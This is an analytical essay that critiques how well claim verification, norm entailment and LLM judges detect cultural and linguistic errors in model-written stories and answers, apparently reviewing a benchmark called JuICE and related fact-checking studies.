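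*An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) found similar gaps when native speakers checked biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali. They checked facts about 32 people per language against Wikipedia in that language, English Wikipedia and the whole internet, and the researchers treated the whole-internet verdicts as correct. Verdicts based on Bengali Wikipedia were much less accurate than those based on English Wikipedia, whether the subject was local or international, famous or obscure. Those based on English Wikipedia were less accurate for local Bengali figures than for international ones. The *JuICE* articles appear to be in English, so the weakness of English Wikipedia is more relevant to them.

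Using more pages would probably help somewhat. When Vu and colleagues let annotators use all of a language's Wikipedia instead of one page, the share of supported facts rose by about three percentage points on average. The gain could be larger for customs, since a biography page already contains much of what Wikipedia has on the person, while information about a custom may be spread over many articles.

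Google has the opposite problem. The claims are broad, and a search for "paratha is a common Bangladeshi breakfast food" will find pages with most of those words. Google results supported 80% of the claims here, compared with 55% in the human check of VeriScore. Easier claims or a more lenient verifier could explain the difference, but *JuICE* does not report how often people agreed with Gemma's verdicts.

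Using the internet improved accuracy more than any other change for Vu and colleagues in Arabic and Bengali. On the cultural texts, the same change reduced recall from 0.24 to 0.09. The two results are compatible because the biography annotators looked only for unsupported statements, while the native speakers here also objected to passages whose claims are true.

The researchers found 2,122 sentences in which Google supported a claim but the collection lists a cultural error in the surrounding words. Between 6,999 and 9,957 sentences must contain a Google-supported claim, depending on how the 2,958 unsupported claims were spread across sentences, so the 2,122 make up 21% to 30% of that total.

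For comparison, about 18% of all sentences in the collection contain an error. *JuICE* does not state this figure directly, but it follows from the results of a separate test in which models judged single sentences. If A is a model's accuracy, P its precision and R its recall, then

share of sentences with an error = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P).

Gemini 3.1 Pro had A = 0.852, P = 0.611 and R = 0.529, which gives 0.18. This result and those of the other models imply that a sentence with a supported claim was at least as likely to contain an error as a sentence chosen at random. One likely reason is that sentences about food or festivals give a writer more chances to make a cultural mistake than generic sentences do.

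### Whether the probe does better than chance

If 18% of sentences contain an error, a program that flagged sentences at random would have a precision of 0.18, about the same as claim verification's 0.17 and 0.20. A program that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.31, well above that of either version, so on this comparison claim verification looks useless for finding errors.

However, the comparison is valid only if the researchers counted a flag as correct whenever the sentence contained any error. *JuICE* describes the scoring in two ways. In one passage, the error span is each unsupported claim, and in another it is the whole sentence. The paper does not give the exact rule for matching a flag to a marked error.

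The count of 2,122 suggests that the rule was stricter. If the scoring was by sentence, the published precision and recall imply that the Wikipedia version flagged about 8,700 sentences, of which about 1,480 contained errors, and passed only about 1,260 sentences with claims. But at least 2,122 sentences with claims contained errors, so at least 640 of those that passed would have to contain errors. It is hard to believe that the error rate was about 50% in the sentences that Wikipedia supported and only 17% in those it did not.

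A rule that required the flagged words to overlap with the marked words would fit these numbers better, because a flag on the wrong phrase in the right sentence would count as a false alarm. Random flagging would score below 0.18 under that rule, so claim verification may be somewhat better than chance. Still, about four in five of its flags are wrong when judged against the native speakers' marks.

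### Errors the probes were never meant to find

The marked errors include spelling mistakes and awkward phrasing, which neither probe is designed to detect, so claim verification's measured recall is lower than its recall on cultural errors alone. If half the marked errors were linguistic and claim verification detected none of them, removing them would double its recall and raise F1 from 0.20 to 0.25 with Wikipedia and from 0.12 to 0.19 with Google.

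Removing errors from the reference set cannot turn a false alarm into a correct flag, so it cannot improve precision. This limits the objection, because with precision at 0.17, even perfect recall would give an F1 of only 0.29. Google's F1 could reach at most 0.33.

The objection has more force against the entailment result. *JuICE* describes the 6.08 errors in passing responses as "culturally problematic content", but that number includes mistakes in grammar and logic. It also includes errors that only the models proposed. A stricter estimate counts only the thick errors that people found for themselves. People found about 46% of all the errors, and 46.5% of those were thick. If the passing responses resemble the rest of the collection, they contain

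6.08 × 0.46 × 0.465 ≈ 1.3

such errors each. This is much lower than six, and some of these errors concern tone or phrasing more than culture. It is still enough to conclude that an entailment verdict does not show that a response would satisfy a local reader.

### Errors that nobody marked

A more serious objection is that some of claim verification's false alarms may be real errors. The collection is probably missing many errors, and native speakers reviewed the passages that the two LLM judges proposed but not those that claim verification flagged.

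Suppose another 20 of every 100 flags turned out to be real errors that everyone had missed. Adding these to both the correct flags and the reference set gives the following scores.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Google Search | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The Wikipedia version would look much better, although it would still be wrong more often than right. Such a large correction seems unlikely for this version, because it flagged almost three quarters of all claims, many of them only because a few general articles did not mention them. The correction is more plausible for the Google version, since a claim with no support anywhere on the web deserves some suspicion. But it barely raises the Google version's recall, so the finding that this version misses most errors is fairly secure.

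### Whether LLM judges have an unfair advantage

*JuICE* reports that both versions of claim verification did worse than every LLM judge in its main comparison. But models proposed more than half of the errors in the collection, so the reference set may favour judges that detect the same kinds of error. The best judge's F1 falls from 0.51 to 0.26 when the reference set includes only errors that people found.

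The researchers do not report claim verification's scores on human-found errors alone, but the published figures allow rough estimates. If the probe's correct flags include human-found errors in the same proportion as the whole collection does, the Wikipedia version's F1 on them would be about 0.12. If every correct flag matched a human-found error, its F1 would be about 0.26, equal to the best judge's. The first estimate seems more realistic, so the judges probably do better on these errors, but the size of their advantage is unknown.

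The statement about every judge also applies only to the main comparison. In another test, a very small Gemma model scored 0.08, below both versions of claim verification.

Gemma 4 31B offers a fairer comparison because it did both tasks and proposed none of the errors in the collection. It scored 0.43 when asked to find cultural or linguistic errors in each response, and at most 0.20 when it extracted claims and checked them against evidence. Some of this gap comes from linguistic errors, which only the direct question covered. But Gemma's precision on the direct question was 0.59, so it could recognise many errors that it could not isolate through claim verification.

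### How far the adapted probes represent the originals

Other versions of claim verification might do better. A stronger extractor would recover some of the claims that Gemma missed, and a wider choice of articles would reduce false alarms. Flagging a claim only when the evidence contradicts it would raise precision, but it would also miss every error that the sources don't cover. Song and colleagues tried asking verifiers to separate contradicted claims from inconclusive ones, but the models did worse than with two labels. Newer models might manage the distinction better.

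Claim verification is also usually applied to a different kind of text. Arora and colleagues asked questions that call for factual explanations, while most responses here are stories and ideas. A probe that performs poorly on a story about a family breakfast may still work reasonably well on an explanation of how Burundi's kings got their names. The low F1 scores are therefore evidence against using this method to find errors in creative writing, but much weaker evidence about its value for factual answers.

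Differences between languages also complicate the comparison. Vu and colleagues found that GPT-4 made 0.08 errors per sentence when extracting facts from biographies in Spanish and 0.14 in Bengali. Their search program placed the best passage in its top five results 86% of the time in English and 52% in Bengali. Newer models have probably narrowed these gaps, but the claim-verification scores for *JuICE* combine four languages, and the probe could be much better in one than in another.

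*JuICE* also changed the entailment test, using Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-4 as the judge and counting verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. It credits the prompt to the CaLMQA paper instead of the CultureBank paper, which may be a citation error. Only 47% of responses passed, while the models that Shi and colleagues tested in 2024 all scored above 62 out of 100. The gap probably comes from a stricter judge, different questions or the 400-word limit, since the newer models are unlikely to know less about these cultures.

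A defender of norm entailment could add that the test was never meant to find errors. Shi and colleagues wanted to know whether a model brings a relevant norm into its advice, and a response can do that while making six unrelated mistakes. This is a good defence of the method, but it limits what a high score means. Shi and colleagues present the score as a measure of "cultural awareness", which a reader could easily take to cover the rest of the answer.

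### Results that are missing

Several results that the researchers could calculate from their existing data would settle much of this.

| Unreported result | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| Claim-verification scores on cultural errors that people found | How does the probe compare with LLM judges on the errors it is supposed to find? |
| Recall for each category of error | Does the probe miss thick errors more often than thin ones? |
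| Share of erroneous sentences with no extracted claim | How many errors does the probe miss before it looks at any evidence? |
| Claim-verification scores by country and language | Does the combined score hide large differences? |
| Number of passing responses with no errors | How often does an entailment verdict coincide with a clean text? |

The second of these matters most for the argument that the probes fail because culture is thick. *JuICE* reports recall by category for LLM judges but not for claim verification. It gives only examples as evidence that claim verification misses thick errors in particular, and these show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

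Other questions need new work from native speakers. They could review a sample of the flagged claims to estimate how many apparent false alarms are real errors, and check a sample of the entailment verdicts.

The comparison also doesn't test how well the probes rank models, which is what researchers most often use them for and where mistakes about individual passages matter less. The collection contains 350 responses from each of three models, so the researchers could compare each probe's ranking of the models with the ranking from the native speakers' marks. Three models would be too few to settle the question, though, because two unrelated rankings of three models agree completely one time in six.

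## Why each probe passes text that locals reject

Even a judge that made no mistakes would pass some text that native speakers reject. Some of these failures occur because norm collections and websites lack the necessary knowledge, which better sources could supply. Others follow from how the two scores work, so neither a stronger model nor a larger encyclopedia would prevent them.

### What one more sentence does to the score

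In logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If the first paragraph of an answer establishes that diners in Japan leave no tip, ten more paragraphs about temples and trains don't change that, however many errors they contain. In ordinary reading, though, a later sentence can undercut an earlier one, for example by adding that most Tokyo waiters now expect 10%. An added error can therefore turn a Yes into a No only if it undermines the norm under test.

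A language model acting as a judge does not follow logic strictly, so a long or confusing answer may lower the probability it assigns to "Yes". That effect would be accidental, since the judge's prompt covers only the norm. Passing answers may also have somewhat fewer errors on average, because a model that gets one custom right probably gets others right too.

Claim verification checks each claim separately, so two texts that yield the same claims get the same score, regardless of how they order or connect them. A missing detail yields no claim, so it cannot count as an error. Adding a supported claim raises any score below 1, even if the detail is out of place.

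In an invented example, a visitor asks what to expect at a first dinner with colleagues in Seoul, and the norm under test is that Koreans pour drinks for older colleagues with both hands.

> Korean colleagues often have dinner together after work. People pour drinks for older colleagues with both hands. Soju is a common choice. The most senior person usually pays.

Suppose this yields four claims, and the search results support all but the one about who pays. We then add the sentence "Bring your manager some cash in a white envelope, a traditional Korean gift." Koreans give cash in white envelopes at weddings and funerals, but at a work dinner it would look like condolence money or a bribe. The extractor might produce the claim that cash in a white envelope is a traditional Korean gift, which plenty of web pages support.

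The table also includes a version without the sentence about who pays. F1@12 is the VeriScore formula with 12 supported claims needed for full recall.

| Version | Entails the norm | Supported claims | Precision | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Envelope added | Yes | 4 of 5 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Who pays left out | Yes | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

A Korean reader would presumably prefer the original to either alternative. Norm entailment can't distinguish the three, and claim verification ranks the original last on both measures.

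The result depends on how the extractor words the claim. If it had written "Koreans give their managers cash at team dinners", the search would probably have found no support, and precision would have fallen to 3/5 = 0.60. The test can catch the error only if the extractor keeps the envelope and the dinner in the same claim, because the verifier cannot restore a connection that the extractor has dropped.

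### True statements that mislead together

Researchers in general fact-checking have measured this weakness on texts that are objectively right or wrong. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia. They gave language models passages retrieved for each name and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death year to a man in American football. Wikipedia supports every statement in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, although it describes a man who never existed.

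Chiang and Lee's revised metric, D-FActScore, groups facts that a reader would think are about the same person and checks each group against a single person's page. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, while Tulu was better at keeping people with the same name apart. The models are old and the names were likely to cause confusion, so the results don't measure how often models combine facts about different people in ordinary use. But the reversal shows that a ranking can depend on whether the metric checks the connections between claims.

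The correction was hard to automate. For Llama, the gap between the two scores was 16.4 points when people checked and 8.9 when a program did, so the program detected only about half of the problem.

A story can mix communities the way these biographies mix people. One Indian reader recruited by Bhagat and colleagues objected to a wedding scene with a Kashi Yatra, a ritual in which the groom pretends to renounce worldly life, because the reader's community doesn't perform it. A checker that accepts any page about Indian weddings as evidence would mark the scene as supported. A checker modeled on D-FActScore would compare everything the story says about the family with sources on one community, which should catch the error if such sources exist.

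It would not catch another story's meal of rajma chawal and sarson ka saag with roti. All these dishes are strongly associated with the region around Amritsar, where the story is set, but a local reader pointed out that people don't usually eat them together.

A text can also mislead by changing the order of events. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote them up as a fluent story in the new order. In the paper's example, Mike is violent towards Amy, and she later goes out with another man, John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to provoke the violence. People who checked 200 of these stories found that nearly all changed the original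 meaning while leaving the events intact.

Zheng and colleagues measured how often a metric scores a truthful summary above a misleading one, where guessing would give 50%. FActScore with GPT-4o mini got 50.5%. The same model got 64.2% when it scored the whole text at once.

They also proposed DoveScore, which multiplies the share of correct events by a score for their order. The order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs that appear in the wrong order. If a summary has three true events but puts the last one first, two of the three pairs are reversed. DoveScore is then 1 × (1 − 2/3) ≈ 0.33, while FActScore is still 1.

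On the full benchmark, DoveScore reached 65.3%, about one point better than having the same model read the whole text. Most of the improvement over FActScore can therefore be achieved without a new formula, by having a model judge the text as a whole. Newer models would probably do this better, but they could do little to improve FActScore, because the individual events it checks are true.

These studies test who did something and when, questions that usually have definite answers. Whether a detail suits its setting is less definite, so the results support the structural argument but don't show how many cultural errors it explains.

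### Black garlic and other odd combinations

*JuICE* reports a probe's verdict on only two of its published examples, one for each method. For the others, the likely verdict has to be inferred from how the method works.

In the norm-entailment example, the entailment judge passed an answer about Korean desserts which states that modern Korean bakeries sometimes put black garlic in chocolate truffles or ice cream. Korean annotators found the claim unnatural, and the paper classifies it as cultural incoherence.

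For this case, the norm in the paper's main text is that garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet, but the norm in the appendix is that Koreans often adapt food to local tastes, with sugared garlic bread as an example. Neither follows from the sentence about truffles, which doesn't mention garlic bread and gives only one supposed case of adaptation.

Perhaps another sentence in the response mentioned sweet garlic bread. If so, the judge was right to answer Yes, and the truffles are a separate error that the test doesn't check for. But the appendix describes the truffle claim itself as "loosely entailed" by the norm, which suggests that the judge may have counted the error as evidence of cultural knowledge. A stricter judge would avoid that mistake but would still miss errors unrelated to the norm. A norm stating that Korean desserts rarely contain black garlic would catch the truffle error,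 but collections of customs seldom list what people don't eat.

The word "sometimes" makes the sentence too easy to verify, because one bakery's web page could support it. A better claim to check would be that black garlic is a familiar dessert ingredient in Korea. The annotators' objection also sounds like a thin error in the main text and a thick one in the appendix. The main text reports that such desserts do not exist, which a single shop could disprove. According to the appendix, the pairing belongs to no recognisable Korean dessert practice, which would remain true even if one shop sold it.

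Another response suggested making *klepon* or *lumpia*, both traditional snacks, at an educational garden in Indonesia. Annotators felt that this did not belong in a list of farming activities. The snacks are real, so a simple claim about them would pass. A more specific claim, that such gardens offer snack-making, might also pass if a few of them do. Better claim extraction could therefore lead to a check that supports text the annotators rejected.

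### What jasmine and *han* mean

One Indonesian story describes the scent of jasmine as "typically a harbinger of peace". The setting seems to be Javanese, and according to the annotation, a sudden smell of jasmine there suggests that a spirit is present. People also use the flowers in funeral rituals. The line is meant to be soothing, but a local reader may find it eerie.

An extractor might produce the claim that Indonesians associate jasmine with peace. Jasmine is one of Indonesia's national flowers and a symbol of purity, so a lenient verifier could find pages that seem to support the claim. A search on a narrower claim, about what a sudden smell of jasmine means in Java, would be more likely to turn up pages about spirits. This connotation error therefore seems catchable, but only because the story states the connotation outright. If the story only showed a grandfather smiling at the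 scent, the extractor would have no general claim to extract.

Norm entailment would need a norm about jasmine to catch this error. But researchers choose the norm before the model writes anything, and the model probably added the jasmine itself. A norm chosen in advance can test whether an expected custom appears, but it can't cover every detail a model may add.

The example for claim verification concerns *han*, a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow. The verifier correctly marked that definition as supported, but the response used *han* in a description of funerals, as though it meant mourning for the dead. *JuICE* describes *han* as a diffuse, historical sentiment much broader than grief at a funeral.

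The paper goes too far in concluding that checking atomic facts has "no mechanism to detect" this kind of mismatch. The conclusion holds for the claim the extractor produced, but "*Han* refers specifically to mourning the dead" is also an atomic claim, and a decent article on *han* should contradict it. The extractor can easily lose the connection between *han* and the funeral because it receives one sentence at a time. The case is therefore stronger evidence against this extractor than against claim verification in general.

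### Statements that are too broad or too narrow

A response in Indonesian contains the phrase *kegiatan keagamaan/pengajian*, which joins the words for religious activities and Islamic study with a slash. According to the annotation, this treats the two as the same and assumes that the students are Muslim. An extractor would probably produce two true claims: that Indonesian students take part in religious activities and that Islamic study is common.

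The extractor would have to infer from a slash the claim that all religious activity in Indonesia is Islamic. The slash could also mean "or", in which case the phrase is harmless. If the extractor did produce the claim, finding a source to refute it would be easy, since any encyclopedia contradicts it.

Norm entailment may reward overgeneralisation. Most norms take the form "people in this group do this". An answer saying that all Indonesians follow a custom entails such a norm, while an answer that more carefully says the custom varies by religion and region might not. CultureBank's agreement levels reduce this problem only if the descriptor states them clearly and the judge considers them.

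A statement can also be too narrow, as when another response said that visitors to Indonesia need modest dress only at religious sites. According to the annotation, people generally expect modest dress in most public places, including malls and markets. The response still entails the norm of dressing modestly at a mosque or temple, so the judge should pass it.

Claim verification is more likely to catch this error because the sentence makes an explicit general statement, but the result would depend on the source. Pages listing the dress codes of famous temples might seem to support the claim, while a guide to everyday manners would count against it.

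### What the text leaves out

*JuICE* classifies the soda in the Seoul sports bar as cultural missingness. The annotation refers to *chimaek*, the Korean pairing of fried chicken and beer. An extractor might produce the true claim that people drink soda in Korean sports bars, but it would produce no claim about beer because the text doesn't mention it.

Omissions are one kind of error that norm entailment can handle better. If the norm is that Koreans drink beer while watching football, a story that mentions only soda should fail. But each norm tests for only one omission, and readers expect dozens of details in a bar scene. A story that had to include them all would be crowded, and requiring just the beer would fail a good story about someone who doesn't drink.

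Omissions from factual lists, such as the incomplete list of Indonesia's minority religions, are easier to test because a complete list exists to compare them with, whereas none exists for what belongs in a sports bar. Each religion named would still pass as a separate claim, so to catch the omission the extractor would have to treat the list as complete and produce the claim that these are all the minority religions Indonesia recognises. A verifier could then check that claim easily.

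### Words with the wrong tone

An idea for encouraging Korean students before an exam used the English phrase "Nailed It!" According to the annotation, the idiom may not sound encouraging to them, and a Korean product would more likely use *hwaiting*, a common cheer, or *hapgyeok*, which means passing an exam. The phrase makes no factual claim, so claim verification has nothing to check. A norm-entailment test with a norm about saying *hwaiting* might fail the text for omitting the word, but it wouldn't identify "Nailed It!" as the problem.

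Another response, in Korean, suggested under the heading "inclusion" that students in wheelchairs "pass" (skip the activity), using an informal borrowing from English. The annotator objected to the casual word and to the idea that letting students skip the activity includes them, and suggested making them referees or coaches instead. An extractor might produce a claim about school rules for wheelchair users, but that claim would leave out the casual tone and the contradiction with the heading.

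A different kind of source, such as a large collection of Korean exam messages, could help with some of these errors by showing whether people use "Nailed It!" in such messages and how often they use *hwaiting*. The checker would need to compare how often phrases occur in similar situations, which neither probe does. Frequency would not explain why the word "pass" is insulting under that heading.

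### The objection to treating culture as facts

Some researchers trace these failures to the idea of culture behind the tests. AlKhamissi and colleagues identify six common faults in cultural benchmarks, two of which apply closely to norms and claims. One is treating the majority's answer as the truth, although anthropologists regard disagreement as a normal part of culture. The other is removing the history, tone and power relations that give an act its meaning. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend recording disputes in the data and accepting more than one "ground truth".

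The paper's evidence for these two faults is uneven. Its table marks assumed consensus in six benchmarks and missing context in only four. The table doesn't mark BBQ or CASA for missing context, although the paper criticises both for it in the text. Neither CultureBank nor CaLMQA is in the table, so applying the critique to these two probes goes beyond what the table shows.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) discusses collections such as CultureBank using indexicality, the process by which a word or action comes to signal something social. For example, saying "pop" instead of "soda" may signal that the speaker comes from the American Midwest. Once enough people notice, "Midwesterners say pop" becomes cultural knowledge in its own right. Online discussions of culture mostly record this kind of knowledge, which shows what people believe about a group and may outlast the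 habit.

Zhou and colleagues argue that collections built from such discussions "can only learn stereotypes". They use "stereotype" as a technical term for a form that people openly comment on, so a stereotype may be accurate. They also consider the collections useful. Even in this sense, "only" seems too strong. A traveller who reports that a Japanese restaurant owner returned a tip is describing an event, so the report is some evidence about behaviour as well as about what travellers find surprising.

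Their argument is more convincing about the ordinary habits that Shi and colleagues acknowledge such collections underrepresent. Many people have written about *chimaek*. In one of the Indian stories, a girl gets a paper ticket from her school bus conductor, and a reader objected that only public buses have tickets. Hardly anyone would post about that, so even a larger collection of comments about culture shock would contain few norms of this kind.

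A separate problem is that the same behaviour can mean different things in different contexts. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of Asian American high-school students who sometimes put on a "foreign speaker" style. The style could help communication with immigrant parents, but among classmates it could be mockery. A norm that records only the group and the behaviour does not distinguish these uses. Jasmine, likewise, may mean one thing at a ceremony and another in an empty house at night.

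### Restating the error as a claim about what is usual

A practical reply is that a checker does not need a complete theory of culture. The checker can restate many thick errors as plain claims about what is usual, such as "beer is the usual drink at a Seoul sports bar during a football match", and then look for evidence.

Bhagat and colleagues turned readers' complaints into questions that come close to testing this. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and people who knew the language or region checked and corrected them. The table shows three of the questions, paraphrased.

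| Kind of error | Reader's complaint | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | The story puts Paona Brajabashi's statue in the wrong place | Where in Manipur is the statue? |
| Unlikely scenario | Odia wedding feasts don't usually include *pakhala*, a fermented rice dish | Which of these three Odia dishes do people typically not serve at wedding feasts? |
| Cliché | The story treats a complex floor drawing as a sign that a woman is educated | Which of these two sentences presents a cliché? |

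The wedding question supports the reply because it turns the reader's objection, that a real dish appeared in the wrong setting, into something a checker can look up. The cliché question doesn't make the objection checkable in this way. To answer it, the model has to recognise a cliché, which is the same judgment the reader made.

Even after this work, two reviewers agreed on whether a question had only one correct answer just 68.5% of the time, compared with 82.2% for whether the proposed answer was correct. For example, people may agree that a wedding menu looks wrong but disagree about what belongs on it.

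Models already seem to have much of the knowledge they need. On English questions based on errors in their own stories, the six models scored between 71% and 87%. These scores make it less likely that the models did well overall, averaging 77%, but lacked the particular facts they got wrong in their stories. Guessing probably explains only part of the scores, because only 29% of the English questions were multiple choice and another 14% were true or false. A model used as a verifier could therefore judge many restated claims correctly if someone gave it the right ones to check.

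Finding the right claims to verify is harder. In this study, a reader had already noticed and explained each error, but an automatic checker starts with an unmarked text. A story with 20 cultural details has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that might clash, and most will be harmless. A model could select the combinations that look odd, but then the model would be finding the errors, as the reader did here, and claim verification would only confirm what it found.

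Checking for what is usual would also flag many good details. Some people in Seoul drink soda at football matches, and a story may be about one of them. The checker would have to read the whole story to decide whether the text gives a reason for the unusual choice or the model didn't know what was typical.

Checking claims one at a time can miss clichés, because no single claim has to be false. One Indian reader complained that a story focused far too much on jasmine. Each mention might be plausible, so a checker that tests whether jasmine is usual would approve them all. A model trained to satisfy that checker might add even more. Counting repeated details across many stories could reveal the repetition.

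Zhou and colleagues suggest that much of this work should aim for localisation, which means adapting a particular application to a specified group of users. This narrower goal would make restatement more practical. A recipe app might need information on which ingredients its users could substitute, while a health chatbot might need to adjust more to medical literacy than to nationality. Local people could write many of the relevant claims in advance for a task this narrow, but not for every story someone might set in Bangladesh.

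## Methods that look for the errors directly

A language model can also read the text and mark whatever seems wrong, as the native speakers did for *JuICE*. This requires no list of norms or extracted claims. Researchers can then compare the model's marks with the native speakers' marks, phrase by phrase.

### How a judge marks a text

The judge receives the user's question, the whole response and one line from it, with instructions to find any "cultural or linguistic errors" in that line. For each error, it copies the exact words, explains the problem and labels it cultural, linguistic or both. If it finds none, it returns an empty list. The prompt doesn't define "cultural error" or give any examples.

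A judge and a reader seldom mark exactly the same words, so the researchers accept partial overlap. They divide the number of words that both marked by the number that either marked, and count a match if the result is above 0.2. If a reader marks "coffee shop" and the judge marks "stopped at the corner coffee shop", the overlap is 2/6 = 0.33, which is a match. If the judge marks the whole 12-word sentence instead, the overlap is 2/12 = 0.17, which counts as both a false alarm and a missed error.

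To choose the threshold, the researchers had Gemma 4 31B decide whether pairs of marks, with their explanations, described the same problem. They then looked for the threshold that agreed best with Gemma's decisions. The median best threshold across the judges was 0.2, where it agreed with Gemma with an average F1 of 0.79. *JuICE* reports no human check of Gemma's decisions, and Gemma was also one of the judges under test. Stricter thresholds lower all the judges' scores but mostly preserve their ranking.

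A more serious weakness is that the overlap rule does not take the explanations into account. A judge that marks the Indonesian line about jasmine for clumsy English still gets credit for finding the connotation error there.

### Scores on all the marked errors

The main comparison covers ten models that were available in May 2026.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
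| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

An average response has 7.1 marked errors. At these rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would find about four of them, missing almost half, and raise four or five false alarms. That is still far better than claim verification, whose best F1 was 0.20. The scores predate models such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so they are weak evidence of what the best judges can do now.

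A simpler test avoids the problem of matching phrases because judges decide only whether a given sentence contains an error. Gemini 3.1 Pro again did best, with an F1 of 0.57. Most judges were right about 78% to 85% of the time, but always answering "no error" would be right about 82% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 had a precision of 0.77 and a recall of 0.24, so most of the sentences it flagged did contain errors, but it missed about three-quarters of the faulty ones. GPT-5.4 mini and Llama 4 Scout had F1 scores of 0.21 and 0.17, below the 0.31 that flagging every sentence would achieve.

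### Scores on the errors people found

Because Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had proposed many of the errors, the researchers also scored the judges only on the errors that people had found. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 0.48, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.46. No judge had an F1 above 0.26.

The low F1 scores are misleading because this comparison understates precision. It excludes errors that only models found from the reference set, but still counts the judge's flags on those errors as false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 of 0.25 and recall of 0.46 imply a precision of about 0.17. Of every 100 flags it raises, about 46 match a validated error, but only 17 match one that people found. The remaining 29 matches count as false alarms even though native speakers confirmed the errors.

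If people found about 44% of the errors, even a perfect judge, one that marked every validated error and nothing else, would have a precision of only 0.44 and an F1 of 0.61 by this measure. The measure also favours judges that flag little. Gemma 4 31B, one of the more cautious judges, had the highest F1.

Recall doesn't have this problem because false alarms don't affect it. Recall fell by about ten percentage points for both Gemini models when the researchers removed the model-found errors, so those errors do seem to have helped the judges.

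Gemini 3 Flash's recall of 0.48 may be higher than the share of one native speaker's marked errors that another would find. *JuICE* does not report that share. On the rough estimate that 300 of the 3,600 accepted human marks were duplicates, a second reader independently found about one in six of the errors the first reader marked. Even twice that rate would be below Gemini 3 Flash's recall. The judge had many more chances to find the same errors, because it made about ten marks per response while a reader made about two. Still, missing half of the errors that people found does not mean a judge is less thorough than a person.

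### Which errors judges miss

The next table shows recall by category for the six judges with the highest F1 scores, using the full set of errors.

| Category | Type | Lowest to highest recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Cultural connotation error | Thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | 0.28–0.47 |
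| Cultural missingness | Thick | 0.19–0.31 |

The same pattern appears among the errors that people found, so it does not come only from the kinds of error that models proposed. *JuICE* describes the fall in recall as sharp, which is fair for missingness but less so for thick errors as a group. Averaged across 14 models, recall was lower for thick errors than for thin ones in all seven combinations of country and language, but only by 3 to 10 percentage points. Weaker judges, which miss many errors of every kind, show a smaller difference.

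Recall for missingness may be low partly because an omission has no definite place in the text. The reader of the Seoul football story marked the word "soda" because the character was not drinking beer. A judge that noticed the same absence might mark "sports bar" instead and get no credit. The prompt also asks for erroneous parts of a line, which directs attention to what the line contains. But recall was just as low in the sentence test, at 0.10 to 0.31, so disagreement over the exact words can't fully explain this.

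### Regional models and differences between countries

The four regional models in the comparison did no better than general ones, even though a model trained for a particular region might know more about local customs. On Korean text, EXAONE 4.5, a Korean model with 33 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.235. Gemma 4 31B, a general model of similar size, had 0.396, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 0.481. On Indonesian text, the Southeast Asian model SEA-LION v4 had 0.263, compared with 0.339 for Gemma and 0.465 for GPT-5.5.

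This is good evidence against choosing one of these models as a judge, but weaker evidence against regional training, because the regional models may have started from weaker general models. The SEA-LION version builds on a Qwen model, and its score on Indonesian text is almost identical to Qwen3 30B's 0.260. A fairer test would compare each regional model with the model its developers started from.

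F1 also varied widely between countries, averaging 0.214 for American responses and 0.419 for Bengali ones across the 14 models. The Bengali responses contain many mechanical mistakes, which are easier to find, and more than twice as many errors overall, so a flag is more likely to land on one. The higher score therefore doesn't mean that the judges understand Bangladesh better than the United States.

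Recall also differs by language, although the texts in each language contain different errors. For Indonesia, average recall on thick errors was 7.1 percentage points higher in English responses than in Indonesian ones. For thin errors, the difference was 3.2 points.

### Giving the judge definitions and examples

Since the basic prompt leaves the judge to decide what counts as a cultural error, the researchers added guidance. One version defined the seven cultural and linguistic categories. Another gave 16 example paragraphs, two for each category and two with no errors. A third combined the definitions and examples. As a control, they used 14 paragraphs with only thin errors and two with none. They took the examples from a few of the questions and left every version of those questions out of the test.

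| Guidance for Gemma 4 31B | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Thin examples only | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.426 |
| Examples of all seven categories | 0.521 | 0.379 | 0.435 |
| Definitions | 0.549 | 0.367 | 0.438 |
| Definitions and examples | 0.521 | 0.385 | 0.441 |

The best version raised F1 by only 0.010. Each figure is an average of four runs with different prompts, and F1 varied by about 0.02 between runs, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

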